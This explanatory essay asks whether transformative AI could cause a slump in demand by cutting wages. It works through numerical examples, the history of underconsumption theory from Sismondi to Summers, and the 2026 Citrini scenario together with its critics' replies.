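# Could transformative AI cause a crisis of weak demand, and what would follow politically?

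## What is a demand shortfall, and how could AI cause one?

A demand shortfall is a gap between what an economy could produce and what its customers will buy. Offices, factories and willing workers stand idle, even though they can produce as much as before. The modern study of these shortfalls began in the Great Depression of the 1930s, when the British economist John Maynard Keynes argued that too little total spending can keep unemployment high for a long time. Some economists and investors now think artificial intelligence could cause a shortfall by raising what the economy can produce while cutting the wages that pay for it. They worry most about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

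The simplest version of the claim is that workers are also customers, so employers who replace them may lose their buyers. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, made this point at Georgetown University in November 2025. He said many technology billionaires had not absorbed that if workers go unpaid "there will be nobody to buy their products" (Combs 2025, *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*). Nineteenth-century theorists of underconsumption made a similar argument, that workers earn too little to buy what they produce.

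Imas illustrates a demand shortfall with a parable in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* An island has 100 workers and 10 owners, who live on fish and coconuts. Someone invents nets that fish by themselves, and the workers move to the coconut groves. Fish gets cheaper and nearly everyone gains. Then someone invents a coconut harvester, and the workers have no other work to move to. They earn nothing, so they can't buy anything. Each owner wants ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island sells 200 units a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

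The parable depends on strong assumptions. The owners want nothing new and see nothing worth building, and the island has no government. Imas doubts that a real economy would shrink this way, and thinks weak demand is more likely to slow AI-driven growth than to reverse it.

### Spending, income and capacity

One person's spending is another person's income. An office worker's restaurant bill pays the cook, and the cook's rent pays the landlord. When the office worker loses their salary and stops eating out, the cook loses income, and then so does the landlord.

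Aggregate demand is total spending by households, firms, government and foreigners on what an economy produces, so it excludes imports (Richmond Fed, *Aggregate Demand*). Potential output is what the economy would produce if everyone who wanted work at going wages had it. An economy is in a demand-deficient slump when output and employment stay below potential because total spending is too low. Automation can open a gap between potential and actual output. In the model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), automation raises potential output, while actual output depends on what people spend.

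Keynesians argue that a drop in spending first reduces production and jobs, because prices, and especially wages, fall too slowly to keep everything selling. Jahan, Mahmud and Papageorgiou explain this view in *What Is Keynesian Economics?*, a primer from the International Monetary Fund.

The labour share is the fraction of national income that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits. In the US nonfarm business sector it moved between 60 and 65 percent from 1970 to 2000, according to Liberty Street Economics' *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Commerce Department figures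 in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The two agencies measure different things, so these figures don't show a three-point fall in three months.

The propensity to consume is the share of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. In *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, a Federal Reserve note, Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025) estimate that American households as a whole spend about 65 cents of each extra dollar of income, excluding government transfers. They also estimate that the top fifth of earners spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while everyone else spends 7.5 cents.

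These wealth figures are easy to misuse because they measure spending per dollar of share value, not per dollar of yearly income. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) puts consumption at about 1.6 cents for each dollar of AI profit that has turned into a higher asset price. If investors pay twenty dollars for a claim on one dollar of lasting annual profit, each dollar of annual profit supports about 32 cents of spending a year. On these numbers, owners still spend much less than workers, but the gap is 32 cents against 65 rather than 1.6 against 65.

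The natural interest rate is the inflation-adjusted rate at which total spending equals potential output. If spending is weak, a central bank can try to cut its own rate down to the natural one, which makes borrowing cheaper and saving less rewarding. The lower bound is the level, near zero, below which the bank cannot usefully cut. With inflation at 2 percent, a rate of zero is minus 2 percent after inflation, so the bank could not reach a natural rate of minus 3 percent. A Liberty Street Economics post puts the American natural rate at about 1 percent in recent years, down from between 2½ and 4 percent before 2000. The rate fell alongside the labour share, though the post warns that this correlation does not prove that one caused the other.

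### An economy of 100 units

In a hypothetical economy with no government or foreign trade, firms produce goods worth 100 and pay 60 in wages and 40 to owners. Workers spend all they earn. Owners spend half of their income, or 20, and firms invest another 20. Total spending is 100, so everything sells.

Now AI moves 10 from wages to owners. Workers spend 10 less, owners spend 5 more, and 5 units of output find no buyer. The general rule is

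lost spending = income moved × (workers' propensity to consume − owners' propensity to consume),

here 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5. If owners spent every extra unit, as workers do, nothing would go missing. If they spent only a quarter of the extra income, the loss would be 7.5.

| | At the start | Just after the shift | If nothing fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 50 | 40 |
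| Workers' spending | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Owners' spending | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Investment | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total spending | 100 | 95 | 80 |

Several things could restore the missing 5. Firms could raise investment by a quarter, from 20 to 25. Owners could spend 30 of their 50, up from 25. A government could tax owners and give the money to workers, but it would have to move the full 10, because owners would cut their spending by half of what they paid in tax. If it instead borrowed owners' idle savings, it would need to transfer only 5.

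The last column of the table shows what happens if none of this occurs. Firms with unsold goods cut production, which cuts incomes, which cuts spending again. Economists call this the multiplier. With income split evenly and investment stuck at 20, output falls until it reaches 80, so an initial gap of 5 reduces output by 20. Owners end up with 40, the same as they had at the start. Fornaro and Wolf get the same odd result in the simplest version of their model, where automation leaves owners' consumption unchanged and workers bear the whole loss.

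In the example so far, AI has only changed how income is divided. Suppose it also lets the economy produce 110, with income again split evenly. At that level of output, workers would spend 55, owners 27.5 and firms 20, for a total of 102.5. Higher productivity has increased the shortfall to 7.5, because investment has not kept up with capacity.

### The chain from automation to slump

Four things must happen together for AI to cause a slump of this kind, and any of them might not happen: AI displaces workers faster than new work appears, the lost wages are not replaced, owners and investors do not spend enough to make up the difference, and policymakers fail to respond.

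**Displacement outruns new work.** Displacement occurs when machines or software take over workers' tasks. New-task creation, the appearance of new work for people, has absorbed many displaced workers in the past, as when farmers went to factories and factory workers went into services. Speed matters because a slow loss of tasks leaves time for new ones to appear. Goldman Sachs economists wrote in November 2026 that a wave of AI layoffs had yet to arrive and that displacement would matter more after 2027, according to *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026).

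Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, thinks the reassurance from history is out of date. The standard model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2018, assumes that only humans can develop new tasks, and Kotlikoff points out that AI now develops products too. This is a fair objection to the assumption, but it doesn't quite settle the matter, because AI could invent a product that still takes people to make or sell. The outcome depends on whether people keep an advantage in enough of the new work.

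**Displaced workers don't quickly replace their lost wages.** A person who loses a job may find another, perhaps at lower pay. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a model of a local economy, includes the share of lost earnings that displaced workers quickly replace in other local jobs. If they replace all of them, demand doesn't fall. A new job in a distant city helps the worker but doesn't restore demand at the shops back home. In the 100-unit economy, if other local employers soon paid out 6 of the 10 lost units, only 4 would have moved to owners and the gap would shrink from 5 to 2.

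**Owners and investors don't make up for the lost spending.** Much of the dispute is about this step, and models differ in how they assume owners spend. In the baseline model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), owners spend none of their income in the sector that automates. *The Reverse Big Push* has an extension in which owners do spend locally. That changes the size of the effect, but under the model's conditions automation still shrinks the market as long as workers spend the larger share.

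Some evidence suggests that total spending depends on who holds the money. Beach and colleagues found that American consumption from 2012 to 2019 ran about 4½ percent below what its earlier relationship with income and wealth predicted. They estimated that the concentration of wealth among high earners accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the slow recovery. These estimates are fitted to national data and cannot rule out other causes. Low consumption also need not leave output below potential, since investment or exports can make up the difference.

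Rich households can nonetheless spend a great deal when their gains are large enough. EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026) cites an estimate by Bigot and Espic that stock-market wealth produced about half of 2025's 2 percent growth in consumption. Fortune (2025) quotes the economist Yaros, who expects spending out of wealth to rise further as retirees become a larger share of the population. Investment also rose in the first quarter of 2026, at annual rates of 17.2 percent for equipment and more than 22 percent for data centres, according to *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*.

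It is doubtful that investment could do this after a much bigger shift of income. Imas considers a case in which the labour share falls from 60 percent to 5 percent. To keep output steady, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than half. Firms that expect weak sales have little reason to invest that much. They might if they expected AI to speed up growth, and Fornaro and Wolf allow that AI could raise aggregate demand in that case.

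**Policy fails.** Central banks can cut interest rates until rates reach their lower bound, and governments can cut taxes or send people money. In February 2026, Citrini Research and Alap Shah published a scenario in which companies replace their staff with AI and then lose their customers. Axios objected in *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* that companies might not be able to shed workers so fast, and that Washington would probably respond aggressively to a jump in unemployment. Fornaro and Wolf's model produces a slump when the central bank holds its inflation-adjusted rate fixed, but they say they are not predicting one. They think policy may determine whether AI causes a slump or a boom.

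A link can also fail only partly. If displaced workers recover half their pay and owners spend some of the other half, the economy may avoid a slump but still grow more slowly than it could.

### A slump, a smaller share and a crash

People use the same alarming words for three different events. The first is the demand-deficient slump shown in the table, in which output drops to 80 and people who want work cannot find it. More spending from any source would bring those jobs back.

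A lasting fall in the labour share makes workers poorer without a demand shortfall if the economy stays at full employment. Suppose firms do raise investment from 20 to 25. Output stays at 100, and everyone who wants a job at going wages has one, but workers now take home 50 instead of 60. Output would have to reach 120 before half of it was worth the old 60. Fornaro and Wolf simulate a milder case, in which the labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent and potential output rises by a tenth. When the central bank maintains full employment, workers' consumption drops at first and later passes its old level. The later rise fits the arithmetic, since 57 percent of 110 is 62.7. But if wages fell so low that many people gave up wanting work, the economy could be at its potential and still leave them destitute.

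A crash in AI investment could cause a demand shortfall without any automation. If investors decide that data centres will not be profitable and investment drops from 20 to 15, spending falls by the same 5 units, while wages still take 60 percent of income. The cause is disappointment with AI, whereas the slump in the parable comes from machines that work well. According to EconoTimes, the economist Menzie Chinn expects the direct damage to American output to be limited, because much of the equipment is imported, so a fall in orders would also cut imports. Chinn sees more danger in lost stock-market wealth. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, likewise judges that share prices have supported spending more than AI construction has, and that their support is more fragile.

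One of these events can set off another. *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (Rosalsky, 2026) cites research on past recessions suggesting that downturns speed up automation. A crash that began with doubts about AI could therefore lead firms to use more of it, leaving workers with less wage income to spend during the recovery.

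## What did underconsumption theorists claim, and what was the reply?

Economists first argued about machines and weak demand after the Napoleonic Wars. British manufacturers had expected to sell heavily to Europe once peace came, but Europe was too poor to buy. In the slumps of 1815 and 1818–19, British exporters sold off stock in Italy, Germany, Russia and Brazil at losses of 25 to 33 percent. Meanwhile, Nottingham stocking makers worked 14 to 16 hours a day for 4 to 7 shillings a week. The Marxist economist Rosa Luxemburg collected these reports in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), which set out her own underconsumption theory. Underconsumptionists thought goods went unsold and workers went hungry because workers could not afford what they made.

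### Sismondi's stocking frames

The Swiss economist J.C.L. Simonde de Sismondi, in *Political Economy* (1815), had no objection to machines while markets were growing. His argument was about what happens afterwards:

1. A machine that does the work of many people costs jobs unless sales of the product grow.
2. Sales grow if a lower price brings in new buyers, but not if everyone who wants the product already has it.
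3. The dismissed workers were customers too, and the owner who replaces them buys less than they did together.
4. So once markets are full, new machines reduce both employment and sales.

Sismondi imagined 100,000 women each knitting 100 pairs of stockings a year by hand. At 5 shillings a pair, the stockings would sell for £2.5 million. Materials would take a fifth of that, leaving £20 for each woman. With knitting frames, 1,000 workers could make the same number of stockings a tenth more cheaply. Sismondi expected customers to keep paying 5 shillings and wear slightly finer stockings, which would employ another 100 people. Building and repairing the frames would employ 100 more, for a total of 1,200 jobs in place of 100,000.

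But customers still pay £2.5 million. At the old wage, 1,200 workers earn £24,000. Even if finer stockings need a tenth more material, over £1.9 million a year that used to be wages now goes to the frames' owners and suppliers. Total spending falls only if they spend less of that money than the knitters did. Sismondi believed they would, because a hundred modest households buy more than a single rich one. He may have been right about consumption, but he did not ask what the rich household does with the rest of its money. If it pays for a new mill, the mill's builders have wages to spend.

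In his *New Principles of Political Economy* (1819), Sismondi tried to show that growth itself leaves goods unsold. Luxemburg quotes his story of a farmer on the edge of a desert who harvests 100 sacks of corn. The family eats 30, and hired workers eat another 30 while they clear new land. The farmer sows the last 40, twice the previous year's seed, and expects 200 sacks next time, and Sismondi's question is who will eat them.

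The story depends on the assumption that last year's income must pay for this year's output. If that were true, a growing economy could never sell everything it made. But producing this year's output also generates this year's wages and profits, which people can spend, so the farmer's mistake is growing only corn.

### Malthus and the reluctant rich

The English economist Thomas Robert Malthus put more of the blame on owners in *Principles of Political Economy* (1820). David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the day, objected, and *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo, Vol. 2 Notes on Malthus* prints his objections with Malthus's argument.

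Malthus argued that workers would like to buy more but lack the money, while capitalists have the money but prefer to save it for their families, and their work leaves them little time to spend it. Their savings become new capital, which is useful only for making more goods. If they save too fast, goods pile up, profits fall, and capital and workers stand idle. Malthus's remedy was a class of people who consume without making goods for sale, such as landlords, servants and officials living on taxes. He didn't think higher wages would work, because they would raise costs and reduce profits.

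Malthus accepted that machines often create jobs. Cheap cotton cloth had attracted so many new buyers that Manchester and Glasgow were growing rapidly. But if machines let Britain make all its home goods with a third of the labour, and foreign trade did not expand, he doubted that the spare workers and capital would be fully employed.

Malthus argued partly that people would rather take time off than work for another plain coat. This is a weak argument for a glut, since people who choose to work less don't lack customers. Ricardo made a similar complaint about another passage, where he thought Malthus was really worried about the motive to produce.

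Malthus made a stronger argument when he compared a nation with a household. A household can save as much as it likes as long as others go on spending, but a nation can usefully save only as much as it can usefully invest.

### Say and Ricardo reply

The best-known answer to all this is Say's law, after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, in *A Treatise on Political Economy* (1803). Say argued that:

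1. People can pay for goods only with the value of other goods, which they or someone else produced.
2. Every product therefore creates buying power equal to its own value.
3. Nobody wants money for its own sake, so people who receive it soon spend it.
4. There can be too much of one product, but not of all products at once.

Sismondi had pointed to English goods piling up in foreign markets. Say replied that Brazil, for example, was producing too little to pay for them, and that English duties kept out much of what Brazil could have sent in return.

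Ricardo extended the argument to saving in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He wrote that a man with £100,000 a year who was given another £10,000 would buy furniture, invest in production or lend the money to someone else who would, rather than lock it in a chest. Each choice raises demand, though for different goods. Ricardo thought Malthus's unproductive consumers helped a manufacturer about as much as a fire in the warehouse would.

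The second step in Say's argument, that whatever customers pay for output becomes somebody's income, is true as a matter of accounting. The third step is a claim about behaviour, and it can be false. Say thought people would spend quickly because money loses value while they hold it. But when prices are falling, money gains value, so they can gain by waiting. Lending doesn't guarantee spending either, because savings in a bank don't fund a new machine until some firm wants one. In the 100-unit economy, moving 10 units from workers to owners left income at 100 but cut spending to 95.

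Luxemburg reports that Sismondi answered Ricardo's followers with the example of the Leipzig book fair. Booksellers there exchange all their books with one another without any reader having bought one.

Ricardo conceded that there could be a universal glut of necessities if everyone gave up luxuries to accumulate capital, though he could not imagine England doing it. Say lived through war, embargoes and a currency collapse. *Jean-Baptiste Say and the Law of Markets* argues that in the world he described, rigid institutions could delay the return to balance for a long time.

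Ricardo denied that capital and workers could both be idle at once, calling it a contradiction in terms because the capital could employ the workers. But an employer also needs to expect to sell what the workers produce, so in slumps caused by weak demand, machines and willing workers are idle at the same time.

### Ricardo changes his mind about machines

In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles*. He had believed that machines benefited every class, but he now thought they often hurt workers, and that workers who opposed them had reasons beyond prejudice.

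Ricardo imagined a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays workers to produce food and other necessities. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine instead.

| | Ordinary year | Building the machine | Using the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Value of new machine | none | £7,500 | none |
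| Capitalist's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At the end of the building year, the capitalist has a machine and £7,500 worth of necessities. He takes his usual £2,000 profit, which leaves £5,500 to pay workers. More than half of them lose their livelihood, although profit has not changed.

This has nothing to do with weak demand, though it looks like a concession to Sismondi. In the last column, workers spend £5,500 and the capitalist spends £2,000, which is enough to buy everything produced. The jobs disappear because the capitalist has put resources that would otherwise have supported workers into a machine. Giving the unemployed more money would mostly raise the price of food, since there is no unsold stock and no idle capital to make more. In a slump caused by weak demand, the same money would put people back to work.

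Ricardo's case is closer to a lasting fall in the labour share. Wages drop from 87 percent of output to 73 percent, and output is also smaller. He expected the damage to fade as cheaper goods let owners save more and hire again. He opposed holding machines back because capital would then go abroad. He also noted that an owner who replaces fifty farmhands with horses feeds the horses what the men used to eat. Senior generalised this point in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), arguing that machines can lower wages if they use up more of workers' consumption goods than they produce.

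### Too much saving

Keynes complained that later Victorian economists simply stopped mentioning the problem of gluts. A. F. Mummery, a businessman, and J. A. Hobson, a schoolteacher, revived it in 1889 in *The Physiology of Industry*. Hobson lost the chance to lecture on economics in London because a professor who had read the book thought it about as rational as a proof that the earth is flat.

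Mummery and Hobson argued that capital is useful only for producing things people consume. Saving adds to capital but reduces consumption, so a community that saves too much will have more capital than it needs to produce what it consumes. They said this would lead to overproduction, falling wages and unemployment.

They anticipated the objection that low returns would discourage saving, and replied that people can save less either by spending more or by producing less. They saw no reason for people to spend more when incomes were falling, and lower production was what they were trying to explain. This answer considers only savers, but lower interest rates also make it cheaper for firms to invest.

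Keynes admired the book but thought it contained one central mistake. In the 100-unit economy before AI, owners save 20 and firms invest 20. On Mummery and Hobson's assumption, if owners tried to save 25, the extra 5 would go into new factories. Everything would sell this year, and the trouble would come later, when there were too many factories. Keynes thought firms overbuilt like this only when they misjudged the future. Usually, he thought, they would not build the factories, because the profit they expected would not cover the interest.

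If firms keep investing 20, 5 units immediately go unsold. With wages still at 60 percent of income, the multiplier then reduces output to 80. Owners end up saving 20, out of a smaller income.

In the 1920s William Trufant Foster, a former college president, and Waddill Catchings, a banker at Goldman Sachs, took a similar argument to a wide American readership. They argued that a dollar spent on consumption takes goods off the market. If a firm instead invests the dollar in a new factory, its workers can buy the goods already in the shops, but consumers have no extra money to buy the factory's output when it arrives. Foster and Catchings wanted the government to keep money flowing to consumers, partly through public works. They were confident enough to offer $5,000 for the best criticism of their book *Profits* (1925).

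They argued as though firms invested only once. If firms keep investing the next year, they pay wages that year too. Demand falls short of output if investment falters, or if output outgrows the money supply and prices don't adjust smoothly. The Depression made the two men look prescient, but weak consumption may not have caused it.

### Who buys the surplus?

Luxemburg asked where the buyers come from when capitalism grows. Workers spend their wages, and owners spend part of their profits on themselves. Owners want to use the rest to expand production, but someone has to buy the additional goods. She did not accept that capitalists could sustain this growth by selling machines to one another without a final customer. She argued that capitalism needs buyers outside itself, such as peasants and colonies. This would explain the drive for empire, and it meant that capitalism would run into trouble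 once it had absorbed these outsiders.

Outside buyers add less demand than they seem to, because they need money to buy with. If a colony pays for cloth by selling raw cotton to the home economy, the home economy's spending on cotton offsets the colony's spending on cloth. As the Polish economist Michał Kalecki later pointed out, only an excess of exports over imports adds to demand. And a firm that orders a machine is a real buyer, whatever its reasons. A better version of Luxemburg's question is why firms would keep ordering machines if they expected poor sales.

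Kalecki's own contribution, from the 1930s, was a short piece of accounting. In an economy without government or foreign trade,

wages + profits = workers' spending + owners' spending + investment.

If workers spend all their wages, those two terms cancel, leaving

profits = owners' spending + investment.

Owners can decide how much to spend and invest, but not how much to earn. Kalecki therefore took the equation to mean that owners' spending determines their profits, so that owners as a class earn what they spend, including what they invest. In the fuller version, government deficits and export surpluses add to profits, and workers' saving subtracts from them.

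This explains why owners in the 100-unit economy ended up no richer after AI cut wages. They were consuming 20 and investing 20, so they could not earn more than 40. Cutting wages can raise a single firm's profit, but it can raise the total profit of all firms only if owners, the government or foreigners spend more.

The equation also shows the standard flaw in underconsumption theories. Low consumption does not by itself mean that demand is too weak, because investment is spending too. In the 100-unit economy, wages could fall to 30 and everything would still sell if owners consumed and invested a total of 70.

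### What Keynes kept

In chapter 22 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes supported the underconsumptionists' policy but disputed their theory. He wrote that raising consumption may be the only way to raise employment if private investment is erratic and long-term interest rates rarely fall below a customary level. But he argued that the underconsumptionists had overlooked that "there are two ways to expand output," through investment as well as consumption.

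Keynes gave the example of an economy that produces 100, with 90 in consumption and 10 in investment, but could produce 115 at full employment. If people's spending habits stayed the same, consumption would rise only to 100, so investment would have to rise by half, to 15. If redistribution made people readier to spend, consumption of 103 and investment of 12 would also employ everyone. Keynes favoured some of both, raising investment and encouraging people to spend more. He saw great benefits in building up capital until it was no longer scarce.

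He also thought slumps usually began when firms suddenly expected much less profit from new projects and cut investment. Expectations can fall so far that no practicable cut in interest rates revives investment. The underconsumptionists would be wholly right only if every kind of capital became so abundant that no further investment could pay for itself. Keynes thought Britain or America might reach that point within twenty-five years if they stayed close to full employment, but ninety years later firms are still investing in new capital, including data centres.

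In chapter 24 Keynes wrote that the fault in classical economics lay less in its logic than in its unspoken assumptions. This is a fair verdict on Say's law, which holds if something always turns saving into investment. The underconsumption argument that survives is about the cases where nothing does:

full-employment saving > full-employment investment, even at the lowest interest rate policymakers can achieve.

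In the 100-unit economy, owners want to save 25 after the shift to AI. Suppose firms invest 20 when the inflation-adjusted interest rate is 3 percent, and one unit more for each point the rate falls. At minus 2 percent they would invest 25, and everything would sell. With 2 percent inflation, a central bank can just barely reach that rate. If each point brought only half a unit of investment, the rate would have to fall to minus 7 percent, far below the lower bound. The argument for an AI slump therefore has to show both that the labour share will fall and that investment will not keep up with saving.

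### Secular stagnation

In a passage from chapter 23 of the *General Theory*, reprinted in *Must-read* by the Washington research group Equitable Growth, Keynes claimed that throughout history the desire to save has been stronger than the inducement to invest. The American economist Alvin Hansen turned this idea into a forecast in his 1938 presidential address to the American Economic Association. Investment had depended on new inventions, new territory and a growing population. With the frontier settled and population growth slowing, Hansen feared that the United States faced secular stagnation, a lasting tendency for investment to fall short of what people would save at full employment.

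Hansen's forecast failed. After the Second World War the birth rate soared, government spending stayed far above its 1930s level, and the economy boomed. His defenders can say that the extra births and spending filled the gap he had described. They may be right, but the theory is hard to test if they can attribute any boom to good luck.

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived the idea in a speech at the International Monetary Fund in 2013. He noted that even the housing bubble before 2008 had not overheated the American economy, and that recovery from the crash had been slow despite interest rates near zero. He suggested that the natural interest rate might have fallen below zero, so that the economy could reach full employment only with the help of a bubble. He later suggested several causes, including slower population growth and a shift of income towards people who save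 more of it. The last resembles Sismondi's argument about the stocking frames.

The years after 2020 count against a permanent version of the theory. Summers himself warned in 2021 that government spending would cause inflation. Inflation rose, and in 2023 the Federal Reserve had its interest rate above 5 percent without causing a deep slump. But the New York Fed economists recently estimated the natural rate at about 1 percent, which is still low. With inflation at 2 percent, that implies a normal interest rate of about 3 percent, so a central bank would have about three percentage points to cut if AI raised saving faster than investment.

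## Can output boom while spending collapses?

"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional account of an AI slump, helped push American share prices down in February 2026. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, and the investor Alap Shah published it in the form of a memo written in June 2028. Critics replied that the story violated the rules of national accounting. They were right about one phrase, but a slump like the one Citrini described can be consistent with those rules.

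### The Citrini scenario

The preface to the original text, Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction". The story runs on a loop:

1. AI improves, and companies lay off white-collar workers.
2. Those workers spend less. Many take worse-paid jobs, which pushes down wages there too.
3. Companies that sell to consumers lose sales and buy more AI to protect their profits.
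4. AI improves again, and more layoffs follow.

In this scenario, American unemployment is 10.2 percent by June 2028, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak. The labour share has dropped from 56 to 46 percent in four years. A product manager who used to earn $180,000 a year drives for Uber and earns $45,000. Software companies default on their loans, which hurts the life insurers that hold the debt, and investors start to doubt mortgages that banks made to people whose salaries had seemed secure.

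Citrini argues that this loop has "no natural brake", because weak sales give companies another reason to automate. In its example, a company cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million, so AI suppliers can prosper even as their customers cut back. But the example contradicts Citrini's claim that every dollar saved on staff goes into AI, because the company puts only half of the $30 million it saves into AI.

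Citrini's name for the result is "ghost GDP", meaning output that official statistics count but that "never circulates through the real economy".

When markets reopened after the weekend, the S&P 500 fell 1 percent. DoorDash and American Express, both harmed in the story, fell more than 6.5 percent, The Edge Singapore reported. Investors were also worried about tariffs, and IBM's 13 percent drop followed an announcement by the AI company Anthropic about modernising old IBM software. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip partly caused by self-published fiction.

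### The replies

Citadel Securities (2026) published one of the best-known replies. Frank Flight wrote it, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The economist Brian Albrecht wrote another, *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Albrecht, 2026).

Both firms in this dispute have commercial interests, so it makes sense to check the arithmetic on both sides. Citrini writes for investors, and its founder has claimed a gain of more than 200 percent on his own portfolio since May 2023, according to *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Shah is chief investment officer at Lotus Technology Management. Citadel Securities is a market-maker, a firm that earns money by buying and selling securities, and its reply carries a disclaimer that the reply is not investment research.

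**Accounting.** Flight started from an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports,

where net exports are exports minus imports. If output rises, something on the right must rise too. Albrecht added that every dollar of output is a dollar of income for someone, so no output can fail to circulate. Pierre Yared, a White House economist, made a similar complaint and called the story science fiction, GMT8 Press reported.

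**Profits.** When labour's share of income falls, a larger share goes to the owners of capital. Albrecht argued that they spend some of this extra income and save the rest, and that their savings finance investment such as data centres.

Albrecht argues that the collapse scenario leaves out prices, which would slow the fall in spending. If AI makes a service cheaper, people buy more of it or have money left for other things. Flight pointed out that Keynes predicted in 1930 that the working week would shrink to 15 hours by the early twenty-first century, but people chose to consume more instead. This counts against Imas's parable of an island whose owners want nothing new. It is less reassuring about laid-off workers, who may want plenty of things they can't pay for.

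**Computing costs.** Flight argued that replacing white-collar workers would take vastly more computing power than the economy now uses. The added demand would raise the price of computing, and companies would keep workers wherever they were cheaper than AI. This limit could be a long way off. Citrini imagines an AI agent doing the $180,000 product manager's job for $200 a month. The manager costs $15,000 a month, so the agent's price would have to rise 75-fold to match. Citrini made up the $200 figure, but if the real gap is anywhere near that large, a modest rise in computing costs wouldn't save many jobs. A shortage of computing also encourages companies to build more, which adds to demand across the economy. Liberty Street Economics reports that the main AI firms committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment in 2025, and that AI-driven demand has been pushing prices up.

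Albrecht illustrated comparative advantage with an imagined AI that is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at care work. To do the care work a person does in an hour, the AI gives up coding that would take a person ten hours, while a person gives up only one hour of coding. It therefore makes sense for people to do the care work, but only while computing is scarce enough that the AI must choose between the two jobs. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a good wage, and Albrecht accepted that wages may fall.

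Flight concluded that a lasting slump would need rapid adoption, almost complete replacement of labour, no government response, very little new investment and unlimited computing. He was right to stress investment and government, but such a slump could happen with far less replacement of labour. In the 100-unit economy, AI moved only a sixth of wages to owners, and output still fell by a fifth when nothing replaced the lost spending.

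### A test with national accounts

In the hypothetical economy below, AI raises potential output from 100 to 105, while layoffs cut consumption from 70 to 64. Whether total spending falls short of potential output depends on the other kinds of spending.

| | At the start | Investment booms | Investment grows too little | All spending falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 70 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
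| Investment | 15 | 26 | 23 | 13 |
| Government spending | 18 | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Net exports | −3 | −3 | −3 | −4 |
| Output | 100 | 105 | 102 | 90 |
| Potential output | 100 | 105 | 105 | 105 |

The last column supports the critics. If every kind of spending falls, output must fall as well. But statisticians count unsold goods as investment in inventories, so production can run ahead of sales for a few months, until companies with full warehouses cut back.

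As the other columns show, the identity allows consumption to fall while investment rises enough to keep the economy at its potential. It also allows output to grow by 2 percent and still end up 3 units short of potential, so people may lose their jobs while the economy grows.

Citrini's scenario fits more than one of these columns at different times. Output grows strongly in 2026 while companies put their profits into AI. By the second quarter of 2027, inflation-adjusted output has fallen for two quarters in a row. Flight and Albrecht both criticized the idea of output rising while demand collapses, but neither addressed this recession. Citrini contributed to the confusion by writing that in 2028 the output is "still there", which makes sense only if "output" means the capacity to produce.

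Albrecht also argued that spending on data centres is the opposite of a collapse in demand, but its effect on demand depends on how much it grows. In the scenario, the largest data-centre companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter, or at most $800 billion a year. Citadel Securities put AI investment at $650 billion in early 2026, so the increase is at most about $150 billion.

If American output is $28 trillion, Albrecht's figure, a ten-point fall in the labour share would move $2.8 trillion a year from workers to owners. If workers spend 65 cents of each extra dollar and owners 32, as the earlier estimates suggest, consumption would fall by about $900 billion. Other investment, government deficits or exports would have to supply the remaining $750 billion. This rough sum shows that Citrini's slump is possible on its own numbers.

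In June 2026 Albrecht reposted an essay that weakens his own case, *Never Reason from an Accounting Identity, Redux* (Albrecht, 2026). He warned that an identity must hold but can't be used to infer causes. In the 100-unit economy, for example, saving equals investment whether firms invest more or output drops to 80.

### When lower prices don't restore spending

Citrini's example company shows how much lower prices can limit the fall in spending. Its staff lose $30 million and its AI supplier gains $15 million. The remaining $15 million goes to the company's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. Suppose each dollar gained or lost changes spending by a dollar for the staff and customers, but by 50 cents for the supplier and owners. Total spending then falls by $15 million if the owners keep the remaining money, but by only $7.5 million if the customers get it.

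Customers may not get much of what companies save by using AI. Xupeng Chen, an engineering researcher at New York University, makes this point in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a formal model of the AI slump. Companies with few competitors can keep their savings as profit. Households also spend heavily on housing, health care and education, where AI may do less to cut costs.

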